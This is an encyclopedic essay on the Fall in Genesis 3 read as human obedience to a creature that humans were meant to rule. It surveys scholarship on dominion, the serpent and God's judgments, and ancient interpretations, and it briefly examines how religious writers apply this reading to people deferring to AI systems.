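# The Fall as obedience to a creature humans were meant to rule, and its use in arguments about AI

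## The story in Genesis and the idea of a reversed order

The Fall is the Christian name for the first human disobedience, told in the third chapter of Genesis, the first book of the Jewish and Christian Bibles. After talking with a serpent, a woman later named Eve eats fruit that God has forbidden. Her husband Adam eats it too, and God expels them both from the garden of Eden. Christians have traditionally traced human sin and death to this episode. Judaism shares the text but does not hold the doctrine of original sin that Christians based on it.

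God had put humans in charge of the animals, but in this scene two humans take an animal's word over God's. Some Jewish and Christian interpreters therefore see the first sin as a specific kind of disobedience, one that reversed the *created order*, in which God ranks above humans and humans rank above the other creatures. Religious writers now draw on this *inversion reading*, or on ideas close to it, to warn people against handing their judgment to AI systems.

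### The story

Genesis begins with two accounts of creation. In the first, God makes the world in six days and calls the result very good. On the sixth day he makes the land animals and then humans, male and female, in his own image. In the New Revised Standard Version's *Genesis 1*, he gives the humans "dominion" over the fish, the birds and "every living thing that moves upon the earth". He also tells them to multiply, fill the earth and subdue it, and he gives plants to humans and animals alike for food.

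The second account starts again from bare ground. God shapes a man out of dust, breathes life into him and settles him in a garden "to cultivate and care for it", in the wording of *Genesis, Chapter 2*, the annotated translation published online by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB). The man may eat from every tree except the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and he will die if he eats from that one. God decides that the man should not be alone, forms the animals and birds from the same ground, and brings them to him to see what he will call them. The man names them all, but none is a suitable partner, so God builds a woman from one of his ribs. The two are naked and feel no shame. God gave the prohibition before the woman existed, and Genesis has no scene in which he tells her about it.

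In *Genesis 3*, the serpent is "more crafty than any other wild animal" that God had made (New Revised Standard Version). It asks the woman whether God has really forbidden every tree in the garden. She answers that God has forbidden only the tree in the middle, which they must not eat from or even touch, though God's command as given did not mention touching. The serpent replies that they will not die, and that God knows eating the fruit will open their eyes and make them like God, knowing good and evil. The woman sees that the fruit is good to eat, pleasant to look at and a source of wisdom. She eats some and gives some to her husband, who is with her, and he eats too. Their eyes open, they realize they are naked, and they sew fig leaves together.

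In the evening they hear God walking in the garden, and they hide. God questions the man, who blames the woman, and also God for giving her to him. The woman answers that the serpent tricked her. God passes judgment on all three without questioning the serpent. The serpent must crawl and eat dust, with lasting enmity between its offspring and the woman's. The woman will bear children in pain, and her husband will rule over her. Because the man listened to his wife and ate, God curses the ground, and the man will labour among thorns for his food until he returns to dust. According to the notes in USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 3*, each punishment affects both the individual and a basic relationship. God then makes clothes for the couple, remarks that the man has become "like one of us", and drives them out before they can also eat from the tree of life and live forever. Winged guardians and a flaming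 sword block the way back.

### Dominion and the image of God

*Dominion* is the rule over other living things that God gives humans in Genesis 1:26-28. It is part of the *commission*, the set of tasks God gives humans before the Fall: to fill and subdue the earth, rule its creatures, and work and keep the garden.

The Hebrew verb translated as "have dominion" is *radah*. Scholars have debated it for decades, mostly in relation to the environment. In 1967 the historian Lynn White argued that Christianity had made it possible to exploit nature with indifference. The University of Aberdeen's annotated bibliography, *Genesis 1.28 'subdue' and 'dominion'*, quotes him alongside commentators on both sides.

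The case for a harsh meaning rests on how the verbs are used elsewhere in the Hebrew Bible. In *Rethinking Dominion Theology*, the biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert (1996) examined other uses of the verb for "rule". The head of a house rules his servants, Solomon's officers rule conscripted labourers, Israel's king rules his enemies, and Israel's enemies rule Israel. In each case, one party has power over another. The verb for "subdue", *kavash*, is harsher still, and elsewhere describes conquest, enslavement and rape. According to the University of Exeter's *Origins of stewardship*, Norman Habel also takes both verbs to mean harsh control.

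Against this, Claus Westermann appealed to the ancient ideal of a king who answers for his subjects' well-being, and Walter Brueggemann compared the ruler of Genesis 1 to a shepherd. When biblical writers want *radah* to mean cruel rule, they often add a phrase such as "with harshness", which Genesis 1 lacks. From this, William Dumbrell (1989), in *Creation, Covenant and Work*, infers that the verb need not mean despotic rule. CASE's *To 'rule over' and 'subdue' the creation*, from an Australian centre for Christian scholarship, goes further and infers that the rule is benign. Dumbrell's inference seems safer, because a verb that needs an extra phrase to mean cruel rule is neutral rather than kind. Hiebert overreaches in the other direction when he writes that *radah*, with Israel's king as subject, always has enemies as its object. But Dumbrell's examples include Ezekiel 34:4, where the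 prophet condemns Israel's own rulers for the way they rule their people.

The context of the verb gives better evidence for restraint than the verb itself. Humans in Genesis 1 may not kill animals for food. God has just blessed the fish and birds and told them to multiply, so human rule, on the reading of the reference site Bible Odyssey, includes helping them do so. The same page proposes the translation "exercise skilled mastery among" the other creatures, because readers easily confuse "dominion" with "domination" and the Hebrew preposition usually does not mean "over". Kings in the Bible also had limited power and faced criticism from prophets, according to the notes in USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 1*. Hiebert accepts much of this but still finds "stewardship" too mild. The first audience farmed rocky hillsides with unreliable rain and might well have thought of the land as an opponent.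 The word "steward" appears nowhere in Genesis 1-2, as the Exeter page notes.

The inversion reading does not depend much on whether *radah* (dominion) means mastery or care, because both camps agree that it places humans above the animals. They would disagree about what the humans in the garden failed to do. If dominion means mastery, Adam should have overpowered the serpent or driven it out. If it means care, he also had obligations to the serpent, and a good ruler may well listen to those he rules.

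Genesis 1 ties dominion closely to the image of God, a phrase the writer never defines. Interpreters once took it to mean a special capacity, usually reason. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the theologian Marius Dorobantu (2022) reports that few still do, because other animals have been found to share so many of the proposed capacities. Some theologians instead understand the image as relationship with God and other people. Others hold the *functional reading*, on which being in God's image consists mainly in ruling on his behalf.

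Support for the functional reading comes from Israel's neighbours. Dumbrell notes that the Akkadian word for "image" could refer to a statue in a temple, a visible sign of the god's authority, and that Egyptian texts call Pharaoh the image of a god. In *Garden Temple*, the biblical scholar Gregory Beale (2015) recounts that an Assyrian king set up an image of himself after conquering new territory. The writer of Genesis 1 gives the whole human race a title that those cultures kept for kings. Beale thinks the image probably also includes some inner likeness that equips humans for the work.

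On the functional reading, bearing God's image mainly means ruling on his behalf. This makes the serpent scene more serious, because humans who let an animal direct them have stopped doing what sets them apart. On the relational reading, the serpent's rank hardly matters, since the damage is to the trust between humans and God.

One difficulty is that the grant of dominion is in chapter 1 and the serpent is in chapter 3, and many scholars, including the USCCB annotators, assign the two passages to different sources. Hiebert treats the Eden story as a rival view of the human place in the world. In that story the man comes from the same soil as the animals, and the verb for his work in the garden, *avad*, ordinarily means "serve". Arthur Walker-Jones, writing in the journal *Zygon*, takes the naming of the animals as a sign of kinship with them. Dumbrell, by contrast, denies that chapter 2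 is a second creation account. Beale regards the naming as an act of rule that copies God's own naming of things in chapter 1, and the work in the garden as the start of subduing the earth. He also cites texts from Qumran, the community associated with the Dead Sea Scrolls, in which Adam rules in the garden. Those texts show that the connection is ancient, but not that the writer of the Eden story had dominion in mind, though whoever placed the chapters side by side made it easy to read the story that way.

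### The inversion reading as an argument

Set out in steps, the inversion reading runs as follows.

1. God set humans over the other animals.
2. The serpent was one of those animals.
3. The serpent contradicted what God had told the humans.
4. The humans acted on the serpent's word instead of God's.
5. So the humans reversed the created order: they followed a creature they should have ruled, against the God they should have obeyed.

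Beale comes closest to stating the whole idea. He writes that Adam should have guarded the garden and cast the serpent out, but instead allowed it to "rule over" him. Dumbrell also writes that the Fall reversed the order of Genesis 2, but he understands the sin differently. He takes "good and evil" as legal language for the authority to decide a case, so by eating, the humans claimed the right to decide for themselves what is good. This fits a little awkwardly with obedience to a snake, since people who want to decide everything for themselves don't want a new master. A defender of the inversion reading can answer that the couple ended up following the serpent even though they meant to follow nobody.

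Genesis 1:28 gives humans dominion over every living thing that moves on the earth, which includes the serpent. Many modern translations also list "all the wild animals" in the grant of dominion at 1:26, which seems to match the description of the serpent as a wild animal, but the University of Virginia's *Genesis 1.26* shows that the Hebrew there has "the whole earth" instead. The later tradition that the serpent was the devil, which the online guide Enter the Bible traces to the Wisdom of Solomon, a Jewish book outside the Hebrew Bible, is a bigger problem for the idea of a reversed order. If Eve was talking to a fallen angel, she may not have been listening to an inferior.

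The theologian Nicholas Ansell (2001), in *The Call of Wisdom/The Voice of the Serpent*, accepts most of the five steps but rejects the lesson people might draw from them. He agrees that the serpent was an ordinary creature and that Adam and Eve failed to rule it. He connects this failure to *idolatry*, which means giving a created or made thing the trust, worship or obedience that people owe to God. In his account, things that humans should govern come to govern them. But he argues that the couple did wrong when they ate, not when they talked with a fellow creature. The serpent could have been a channel of God's wisdom if they had weighed its words against what God had already told them.

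Ansell even calls the serpent the first victim of human evil, and doubts that it meant to deceive anyone. That is hard to reconcile with the woman's complaint that it tricked her, which he attributes to her shifting the blame. But his main distinction, between hearing a creature out and obeying it against God, holds even if the serpent was lying.

### The same argument about AI

An argument about AI can take the same form. The reconstruction below marks where it adds two assumptions to the Genesis argument.

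1. God set humans over the rest of the created world, including whatever they make from it.
2. An AI system is an *artefact*, a thing that humans make, so it stands below them as the serpent did. **Added assumption: an AI system can fill the serpent's place.**
3. AI systems sometimes give people answers that conflict with what God asks of them.
4. People act on those answers.
5. So they reverse the created order and repeat the fault of Eden. **Added assumption: heeding an inferior was the fault.**

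People already act on what machines tell them. Dorobantu writes that algorithms largely decide what appears in a social media feed, which films and music a service suggests, how much a bank will lend, and which medical procedure suits a patient. Software that chooses or ranks what a person sees, as in his first two examples, is called a *recommendation system*. He observes that people dislike the loss of control in principle but like the convenience more, and he finds it easy to imagine them willingly handing over most decisions.

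Dorobantu asks whether humans would still be distinctive in such a world. This raises a problem for anyone who combines the functional reading with a warning about AI. If the image of God consists in ruling creation well, a machine that looked after creation better than humans do might seem the better image. He replies that humans have a priestly calling to raise the world towards God, which competent management would not fulfil.

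Each marked assumption fills a real gap in the argument. The serpent is a living thing that God made, and Genesis 1 names its kind among the creatures that humans rule, but the chapter does not mention artefacts. Adam and Eve heeded an inferior and broke God's command in a single act, so the story alone does not show which of the two made the act wrong. People can usually follow an AI's advice, such as a film recommendation, without breaking any divine command. If the argument is only about advice that conflicts with a duty to God, it covers few cases, and in those the act would be wrong whoever had recommended it. If it is about machine advice in general, it depends entirely on the difference in rank.

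Several kinds of evidence bear on these steps. The wording of Genesis is evidence of what its writers meant, and ancient and medieval commentaries are evidence of whether earlier readers also saw a reversal of rank. The strength of modern theologians' arguments depends on whether a reader accepts their premises. Religious writing about AI shows who draws the comparison with Eden and how much weight they put on it. Experiments and surveys measure how readily people follow a machine, including when it is wrong. Evidence of what an author meant or how people behave is not enough to show that a behaviour is sinful, because that also requires a premise about whom people ought to obey, which has to be argued for.

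## What the wording of Genesis 1-3 supports

The inversion reading begins with the claim that the serpent was one of the creatures God had placed under human rule. The Hebrew supports this, although chapter 1 is less clear on the point than it appears in many translations.

### The serpent among the animals

In 1:24-25 God makes three kinds of land animal, which English Bibles usually call livestock, creeping things and wild animals. The Hebrew of 1:26, which the biblical scholar Catherine McDowell prints in *Human Identity and Purpose Redefined* (2021), lists only livestock and creeping things among the land animals that humans will rule. Translators who add the wild animals follow the ancient Syriac version. The omission complicates the inversion reading, because in 3:1 the writer compares the serpent with the wild animals.

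The problem mostly goes away because snakes also fit among the creeping things. *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?* (2026), a blog post, quotes Victor Hamilton, who puts snakes in the creeping class, and Gordon Wenham, who puts reptiles there along with mice and insects. The serpent would fit even if it had legs until God sentenced it to go on its belly in 3:14. In 1:28 God gives humans rule over every living thing that "creeps" or "moves" on the earth, and in 7:21 the same Hebrew verb covers birds, livestock, wild animals and even people.

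Chapters 2 and 3 also place the serpent among the animals the man named, independently of chapter 1. In 2:19 God forms every "beast of the field" and brings them to the man to name. The same Hebrew phrase appears in 3:1, where the serpent is craftier than any beast of the field that God had made, and in 3:14, where God's curse compares the serpent with livestock and the beasts of the field. Something could be craftier than every wild animal without being one, but the comparison in the curse makes little sense unless the serpent is an animal.

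Whether naming the animals made the man their ruler is harder to say. Hamilton and H. L. Ellison, another commentator quoted in the blog post, both think it did. Ellison cites 2 Kings, where the rulers of Egypt and Babylon rename the kings they install in Jerusalem. The Adventist scholar Gerhard Hasel, in *Man And Woman In Genesis 1-3*, also treats naming as an act of power. The Old Testament scholar Richard Hess, in *The roles of the woman and the man in Genesis 3*, disagrees. He thinks the man was working out what each creature was like and finding a word for it. He points out that in the Babylonian epic *Atrahasis*, lesser gods give the mother goddess the title "Mistress of all the Gods" without becoming her masters. Similarly, in Genesis 16:13, Hagar, a runaway slave, gives God a name.

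David Clines objected that naming can be both discernment and domination. Hess answers that a reader should assume domination only where the writer states it. Hess's argument is stronger on this narrow point, since Hagar's case shows that naming alone does not establish domination. But the naming scene does show a difference in standing between the man and the animals, because it ends with the remark that none of them was a fit partner for him, and God then makes someone who is.

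If the man understood the animals well enough to name them, as Hess's view of naming implies, he knew that the snake was shrewd. Genesis contains no hint that he told the woman, who was not there for the naming. His fault would then lie less in failing to command an animal than in failing to share or use what he knew about it.

A remaining objection is that the grant of dominion and the serpent come from different sources, which scholars usually call the Priestly writer and the Yahwist. McDowell thinks the final editor deliberately set the two accounts side by side, with 2:4 linking them as the focus narrows from the whole world to the garden. Ian Hart, in *Genesis 1:1-2:3 as a Prologue to the Book of Genesis*, sees the opening account as a careful prologue whose theme of human work continues through the book. Both replies concern the finished book and don't show what the Yahwist had in mind.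 Someone who reads Genesis as scripture may not care, because Jews and Christians received the finished book. A historian asking about the Eden story alone has less evidence that humans were meant to rule the animals, namely the man's naming of them and his job in the garden.

### Adam as guard

God puts the man in the garden to "work" it and "keep" it (2:15). The Hebrew verb for "keep" is *shamar*, which can mean "look after" or "guard". Much of Beale's account of the Fall depends on this verb.

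Beale observes that when *shamar* appears elsewhere in the Hebrew Bible together with *avad* ("work" or "serve"), the context is always religious. In about ten places Israelites serve God and keep his word, and in five priests keep the service of the tabernacle, the tent shrine that came before the temple. He concludes that the garden was a sanctuary and that Adam was its priest as well as its king. Priests had to keep unclean things out of the sanctuary, and snakes are unclean under the food laws of Leviticus.

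Beale then connects 2:15 to the commission in chapter 1. God tells the humans to subdue the whole earth but puts them in one garden surrounded by harsher land, so Beale infers that God wanted them to expand the garden, and his presence with it, until they filled the earth. Being in God's image gave them the means to do this, and their children would provide the people needed. Adam's job also included keeping order inside the garden, and Beale thinks it would logically have extended to teaching Eve the command about the tree.

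Adam therefore failed at his whole job when he let the serpent rule him. An unclean animal got into the sanctuary, and he and Eve lost the garden they should have enlarged. In a later book, *A New Testament Biblical Theology*, Beale adds that subduing the serpent would have repeated on a small scale God's subduing of the dark chaos in chapter 1. He thinks Adam should have recognised the serpent as evil and judged it in God's name at the forbidden tree.

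Beale drew on the Reformed scholar Meredith Kline, who gives the best evidence for "guard". Kline (2012), in *Prologue, Lecture 20*, a transcript of his teaching, points to 3:24, where God stations winged cherubim "to guard" the way to the tree of life. The verb is again *shamar*, and Kline remarks that nobody thinks the cherubim were there to garden. On his reading, they take over the job God had just removed from Adam.

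Kline also states the inversion reading more bluntly than Beale does. Kline (2012), in *Prologue, Lecture 21*, lists what the couple had already done wrong before anyone touched the fruit. They had gone along with it when the serpent approached the woman instead of her husband. They had not objected to an animal "acting like he was the peer, the equal or even the superior" of humans. And they had welcomed into the garden an intruder they had a duty to keep out. Kline says the eating is an anticlimax after all this.

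Kline also argues that the couple deferred to someone they outranked whether Eve was talking to a snake or to the devil. He holds that the snake was a real snake that Satan used, and that God had given Adam authority to judge even angelic beings. This makes the inversion reading consistent with the Christian tradition about Satan, but the claim that humans outrank angels comes from Kline's wider theology, not from the Eden story.

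John Walton's support is more qualified. Beale quotes him as agreeing that working and keeping the garden in 2:15 expresses the subduing and ruling of chapter 1, and that people would gradually have extended the garden. But Walton thinks Adam's task is mainly to maintain the order of a sacred place, and he told Christianity Today that the sin resulted in the loss of access to God's presence. He also thinks Israelites would have seen the serpent as a chaos creature from outside the ordered world. On that view Adam still fails to keep disorder out, but the serpent poorly represents the obedient livestock and birds of chapter 1.

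Daniel Block argues against the idea that Eden was a temple in *From Creation to New Creation* (2013), a volume of essays honouring Beale. He once accepted the case, but now thinks that all thirteen proposed links between Eden and Israel's sanctuary, including the verbs in 2:15, are either illusory or open to another explanation. Cherubim, for example, also guarded palaces and royal gardens and held up the thrones of human kings. He thinks the tabernacle and temple copied Eden, but that this does not make Eden a temple. He regards the man of chapter 1 as a king, God's deputy over the other creatures. McDowell accepts that Eden was a sanctuary but calls the word "priestly" an anachronism. She also notes that Mesopotamian kings called themselves farmers or cultivators, so the man could tend the garden as a king even if Eden was not a temple. Beale sees him as both priest and king, but the inversion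 reading only requires him to be a king.

Paul Henebury's *The Creation Narrative*, part of a series on the conservative Protestant site SharperIron, argues against reading Adam as a guard. Henebury says that *shamar* usually means "keep", and that a guard makes sense only if evil was already present outside the garden, in a world God had just called very good. He adds that guarding against Satan would have been a strange blessing. He quotes James Hamilton, who accepts that Adam should have subdued the serpent but concedes that this is "an interpretive judgment that the text does not explicitly describe". In the comments below the article, Henebury also objects that Beale places the sin at the wrong point, since Adam sinned by eating the fruit.

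One commenter gave Henebury a good answer on the timing. God called the world very good when he finished it, but the serpent appeared later, and a duty to rule the animals could apply to a situation that did not exist when God imposed it. Block's reading of the verb "subdue" supports this, because he takes it to mean that even in a very good world some creatures might resist and need checking.

Henebury's point about where the sin lies is harder to answer. In 3:11 God asks the man whether he has eaten from the tree, and never asks why there was a snake in the garden or why the man had not driven it out. The verb *shamar* can mean either guarding or looking after, even in the neighbouring chapters. It describes the cherubim guarding the tree of life, and Cain uses it in 4:9 when he asks whether he is his brother's keeper. "Guard" is a fair translation of *shamar* in 2:15, but the verse does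 not require it.

In his notes, Beale reads "fill the earth and subdue it" as a command, perhaps with a promise inside it, and reports that Walton calls it a blessing that sets out a privilege. If it was only a privilege, Adam and Eve gave up something good by following the snake, but the only order they broke was the one about the fruit.

### The conversation and the wish to be like God

The serpent and the woman never mention rank in their conversation. The serpent claims no authority over her, and she does not treat it as a master. Hess compares each line with the original command in 2:16-17 and shows how the command changes as they talk.

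God had told the man, with an emphatic verb, that he could eat from every tree in the garden. The serpent repeats this nearly word for word but puts "not" in front of it, so that God seems to have forbidden them all. The woman corrects the serpent, but she leaves out the emphasis and the word "every", which makes the permission sound smaller than it was. She also identifies the forbidden tree only by its position in the middle of the garden, whereas God had called it the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. Without the name, the reason for the ban is missing, and death sounds like an absurd penalty for eating some fruit.

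She also adds the rule against touching. Hess thinks commentators have made too much of this, since the only reason to touch the fruit would be to eat it. He gives more weight to her last change. God had said that the man would "surely die" on the day he ate, but she says only "lest you die", leaving out both the day and the emphasis. The serpent then brings back the emphatic form to deny it, saying "you will not surely die". It also mentions the knowledge of good and evil, which she had left out, and presents it as a benefit that God is keeping to himself.

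Hess finds that the couple made two errors. They were ungrateful for what God had given and careless with what God had said. He attributes both errors to a desire to know as God knows and to use God's gifts however they liked, an ambition he also sees in the tower of Babel (11:1-9). He notes the irony that they listened to the snake when they should have listened to God, but the snake's rank plays no part in his explanation of what went wrong.

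The wording of Genesis 3 favours reading the Fall as an attempt to rise to God's level. In 3:5 the serpent tells the couple they will be "like God, knowing good and evil". In 3:6 the woman wants the tree for the wisdom it can give, and Hasel takes her to be reaching for a higher sphere of existence. In 3:22 God says the man has become "like one of us". No verse describes the couple as having sunk below an animal.

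Scholars who doubt that the story is about a fall do not support the inversion reading either. Karalina Matskevich's doctoral thesis on gender in Genesis, *The Subject and the Other* (2013), surveys several of them. James Barr thought that knowledge and eternal life belonged to God alone, and that God was unwilling to share them. Tryggve Mettinger takes the story as a test of obedience, like God's demand that Abraham sacrifice his son. Terje Stordalen sees God as a landowner who stands to lose his gardener, because knowledge would show the humans the way out. Matskevich suspects that God wanted them to leave all along, since the earth had needed someone to work it from the start (2:5). None of these views depends on the snake being a creature humans were meant to rule.

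A supporter of the inversion reading can fairly ask why, in that case, the tempter is an animal, since anyone could have offered divine wisdom and the writer specifies that the offer came from one of God's own creatures. Part of the answer is that people in the ancient Near East associated snakes with wisdom, as Hess notes. That association is enough to explain the choice of animal without any appeal to rank. Nicolas Wyatt went further and connected the serpent with the Canaanite god El, reading the story as an attack on a rival religion, but Hess thinks this theory needs more explicit evidence.

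Both readings can still be true if the couple wanted to be like God and followed the serpent's advice to get there. Someone who holds both can say that the humans tried to rise above their place and ended up below it. That is a reasonable inference from the story, but the writer states only that they tried to rise.

### The sentences God passes

If God objected to the reversal of rank, the objection should appear in the judgments in 3:14-19. He speaks to the serpent, then the woman, then the man. Kline explains this as the order in which the sin arose, but it is also the order in which the three appear in the scene.

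The serpent's punishment comes closest to being about rank. The Hebrew plays on the words *arum* ("crafty"), used of the serpent in 3:1, and *arur* ("cursed"), used of it in 3:14. Both verses use the preposition *min* to relate the serpent to the other animals. Allen Ross, one of the commentators in *Who Has Dominion, Man or Animal?*, infers that the punishment matches the crime, with the cleverest animal becoming the most cursed. Hamilton thinks "cursed above all livestock" makes little sense and prefers "banned from", which would mean that the serpent loses its place among the animals. Kline thinks the preposition allows either reading. The serpent must also crawl and eat dust, a sign of a defeated enemy elsewhere in the Bible, and the woman's offspring will strike at its head.

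God curses the serpent for deceiving the woman. The curse begins "because you have done this", and "this" refers to the deception she has just complained of. God does not accuse the serpent of rising above its station. He does humble it and put it under human feet, so readers who already think the Fall inverted the proper order between humans and animals will see that order restored.

God gives a reason in only one of the other two judgments. In 3:17 he tells the man that he is judged because he listened to the voice of his wife and ate from the tree God had commanded him not to eat from. In Hebrew, to "listen to the voice" of someone often means to obey them, so God is faulting the man for obeying the wrong voice. This is the closest verbal support the inversion reading has, but the voice is his wife's, not the serpent's. The woman did listen to the serpent, but the judgment on her (3:16)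 has no "because", as Hess points out. God includes her in the judgment for taking part but does not single out anything she did.

Listening to his wife cannot be the man's whole fault, because in Genesis 21:12 God tells Abraham to listen to Sarah's voice and do whatever she says. It was wrong in the garden because it meant breaking God's command about the tree, cited in the rest of 3:17.

The later part of the chapter also fits poorly with the idea that human rule over the earth is restored. The serpent is lowered, but the humans do not regain their former place. Matskevich notes that the man leaves the garden to "serve" the ground, the same verb as in 2:15. The earth now feeds him or fails to, and she describes it as taking over God's role as his metaphorical master.

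The final piece of evidence comes from the next chapter. Before Cain murders his brother, God warns him that sin is crouching at the door, that its desire is for him, and that he must rule over it (4:7). The Hebrew verb for "crouch" mostly describes animals lying down, and in 49:9 it describes a lion. Cain therefore faces something like a beast, and God explicitly tells him to master it. This could be read as the instruction Adam should have followed.

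Genesis 4:7 uses the verb *mashal* for "rule", whereas chapter 1 uses *radah* for human rule over animals. Hess (2005) notes in *Genesis 1-3* that "desire" and "rule" are paired only in 4:7 and in 3:16, where the woman's desire is for her husband and he will rule over her. If 4:7 echoes an earlier verse, it echoes 3:16. The meaning of "desire" is disputed. Susan Foh took it as a desire to dominate, and Hess follows her. Matskevich cites Joel Lohr, who argued for "return", which is how the ancient Greek translators understood the word in 4:7. On either reading, the verse pictures wrongdoing as an animal that a person ought to control, but God gives Adam no such instruction about the serpent.

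### A rank between the man and the woman

Some interpreters go further and find four ranks in the created order, with God above the man, the man above the woman and the woman above the animals. On this reading, chapter 3 reverses the order, because the serpent directs the woman, the woman directs the man, and the man disobeys God.

The evangelical scholar Kenneth Mathews (2025), in *The Garden Story, Part 1*, holds this view, according to an AI-generated summary of his lecture. He thinks God restores the order in the judgments by subjecting the serpent to the woman's offspring, the woman to the man, and the man to God through labour and death. Kline takes a similar view, counting the couple's neglect of the husband's authority among their failures, and thinks Satan approached the woman to subvert that authority. He says God honoured the proper order by questioning the man first.

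Wayne Grudem is the best-known modern defender of the view that the man was placed above the woman before the Fall. Christianity Today's *Women's Ordination Begins in Genesis 1-3* lists seven of his arguments, including that God made Adam first, that Adam names Eve, that God makes her as his "helper", and that God speaks to him first after the sin. Grudem reads "he shall rule over you" in 3:16 as the distortion of a relationship that already had a leader. The article sides with William Witt, who finds only equality in chapters 1 and 2 and its breakdown in chapter 3.

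The objections are strong. In 1:28 God gives rule over the animals to "them", the male and the female. Hasel stresses that neither receives more than the other, and that the word for "helper" in 2:18 describes God in most of its uses. Naming does not help Grudem much either, even if it expresses power. Hasel shows that the usual naming formula in Genesis has both the verb "call" and the noun "name", but the noun is missing in 2:23, when the man first greets the woman. He names her in the full sense only in 3:20, after God has passed judgment.

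Hess argues that God questions the man first because the man received the command, and because the scene has a mirror pattern, which Hebrew storytellers often used. The serpent, woman and man enter in that order, and God then deals with them in reverse. Hess also questions the basis for the husband's authority, since no one in the story mentions it. He thinks the serpent was challenging God's authority. He reads 3:16 as a description of life after the Fall, not a command, just as the verses about thorns do not forbid people to use weed killer.

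The man's presence also counts against the four ranks. In 3:6 the woman gives the fruit to her husband, "who was with her". Faithroot's *Fall and Judgement* supports male leadership in marriage but still rejects the ranks, citing this phrase and the rule given jointly to man and woman in chapter 1. If the man stood there silently throughout, he heard the serpent directly, not through a chain of command. The phrase appears only when they eat, so it does not prove that he heard everything. But the serpent's verbs are plural in Hebrew, as though it were addressing two people.

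The inversion reading holds whichever human was in charge, and whether they acted together or one after the other. It requires both humans to outrank the serpent, and 1:28 puts both above it. Both then acted on an animal's word against God's. Kline's complaint that the animal behaved like a superior would also stand without his remarks about husbands.

Dropping the claim that the man ranked above the woman weakens the inversion reading, though, and its supporters rarely mention this. Genesis 3:17 is the only verse in the chapter where God faults anyone for listening. On the four-rank version, God blames the man there for heeding an inferior he should have led. If the woman was his equal, God blames him for obeying an equal in violation of a command, and the verse no longer involves a difference in rank.

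## How ancient and medieval interpreters read the scene

Genesis 3 never states that the humans sank below an animal, but readers were already drawing that conclusion in antiquity. Most saw the reversal as a penalty, in which animals stopped obeying humans after humans disobeyed God. A few went further and counted the reversal as part of the offence, because Eve took advice from a creature she was supposed to rule. The inversion reading needs this stronger claim. Its clearest early defenders were a fourth-century Greek preacher and a sixteenth-century Protestant Reformer.

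### Seth and the beast

The *Apocalypse of Moses*, an ancient retelling of what happened to Adam and Eve after Eden, devotes a scene to the reversal. The book survives in Greek, its date is uncertain, and scholars disagree about whether its author was a Jew or a Christian. Adam, dying in great pain, sends Eve and their son Seth back towards the garden to beg for a healing oil. On the way a wild beast attacks Seth. Eve asks it how it dares to fight the image of God, and whether it has forgotten that God long ago made it subject to that image.

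The beast answers Eve that her greed and her wailing are her own affair, "for (it is) from you that the rule of the beasts has arisen". It adds that the nature of the animals also changed when she opened her mouth to eat the fruit. Seth orders the beast to be silent and to stay away from the image of God until the day of judgment. It obeys and runs away, leaving him wounded.

The Greek word for "rule" here, *archē*, can also mean "beginning", so the beast might only mean that the trouble with animals started with Eve. Gary Anderson's English translation uses "rule", and Harro Koning (2022) likewise writes of a "reign" of the animals in *Adam's Animal Farm*, a study of the book's ideas about sin. They are probably right, since the beast is answering Eve's reminder of its subjection.

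Later Eve tells her children her own story of the Fall. God had put the male animals in Adam's charge and the females in hers, and had set both of them to guard the garden. This is an ancient precedent for Beale's picture of Adam as a guard, though here Eve is a guard as well. The serpent was one of Adam's animals. The devil asks it why it eats the weeds of Adam and his wife when it could eat from paradise, and persuades it to lend him its mouth. Speaking through it, he tells Eve he is sorry that she and Adam "are like animals". She opens the garden to the serpent herself, and it makes her swear to give the fruit to her husband too.

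The *Apocalypse of Moses* fills a gap in Genesis, where God tells the man that he is judged for listening to his wife but gives the woman no such reason. Here God tells Eve that she will suffer because she has "hearkened to the serpent" and broken his commandment. So at least one early reader thought that listening to the serpent was part of what she did wrong. But God does not add that the serpent was beneath her. When God warns Adam that the beasts he once ruled will rebel, the only reason given is that Adam broke the commandment. The scholar John Levison, whom Koning cites, aptly calls this rebellion an "inversion of human dominion", but it followed the sin.

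Koning thinks the attack on Seth is the last of three connected attacks. In the first, the devil wins over the serpent, Eve and Adam in turn. In the second, Eve dreams that Cain is drinking his brother's blood, Adam fears that "the enemy" is making war on their sons, and they find Abel dead. The writer uses the Greek verb for making war only for this enemy and for the beast that attacks Seth. Koning concludes that Cain and Seth stand for two ways of living. Those who do good drive away the devil and the beast, and those who do not are overpowered by both.

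He finds the same pattern stated plainly in the Testaments of the Twelve Patriarchs, a collection of moral speeches written in the voices of Jacob's sons. Naphtali promises his children that if they do good, the devil will flee and the wild beasts will fear them. But the devil will make anyone who does not do good his own instrument, "and every wild beast will master him".

The argument is weakest on Seth. Nobody in the story says that he wins because he is good, and Koning himself calls the idea only "at least possible". Other scholars credit the image of God in Seth, or the promise in Genesis 3:15 that the woman's offspring will strike the serpent's head. The image of God seems the better explanation, because Seth appeals to it and the beast repeats the phrase as it backs away. Rivka Nir suggests that the beast is the devil, which is a bigger problem for anyone reading the story for its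 view of animals. Koning answers that the beast acts on its own and that the writer uses the general word for an animal. His reading seems more likely, since the writer names the devil freely elsewhere.

Koning also draws on Philo, a first-century Jewish philosopher in Alexandria who placed the struggle inside the person. Philo took the serpent as a symbol of pleasure and compared the passions to wild beasts, which the mind ought to steer as a charioteer steers horses. He thought real animals would become tame only after people had tamed the ones in their souls. For Philo, the reversal that matters is reason obeying appetite, and the talking snake is only a way of picturing it. This reading had a long influence on Christian theology.

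### Rule or go down

In Genesis Rabbah, a rabbinic commentary compiled around the fifth century, Rabbi Chanina reads the verse that grants humans dominion, Genesis 1:26, as a warning that they can lose it. Ancient Hebrew scribes did not write vowels, and the consonants of "let them rule" can also suggest *yarad*, "go down". In the translation in *Midrash Genesis Rabba (Vilna edition), 8:12*, on the online Jewish library Sefaria, God says "have dominion" if a person merits it, and otherwise the person "will be taken down". The two phrases differ by one letter in the Hebrew, which Sefaria's *Dominion vs. Stewardship* prints alongside an English version.

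Another rabbi, Yaakov of Kfar Chanin, says that those who act in God's image will rule and those who do not will go down. He adds that people in God's image will rule over whatever is not in it. The English translator explains this in brackets as "wicked people and animals", but the Hebrew does not mention either, so the saying may be more about good and bad people than about humans and beasts.

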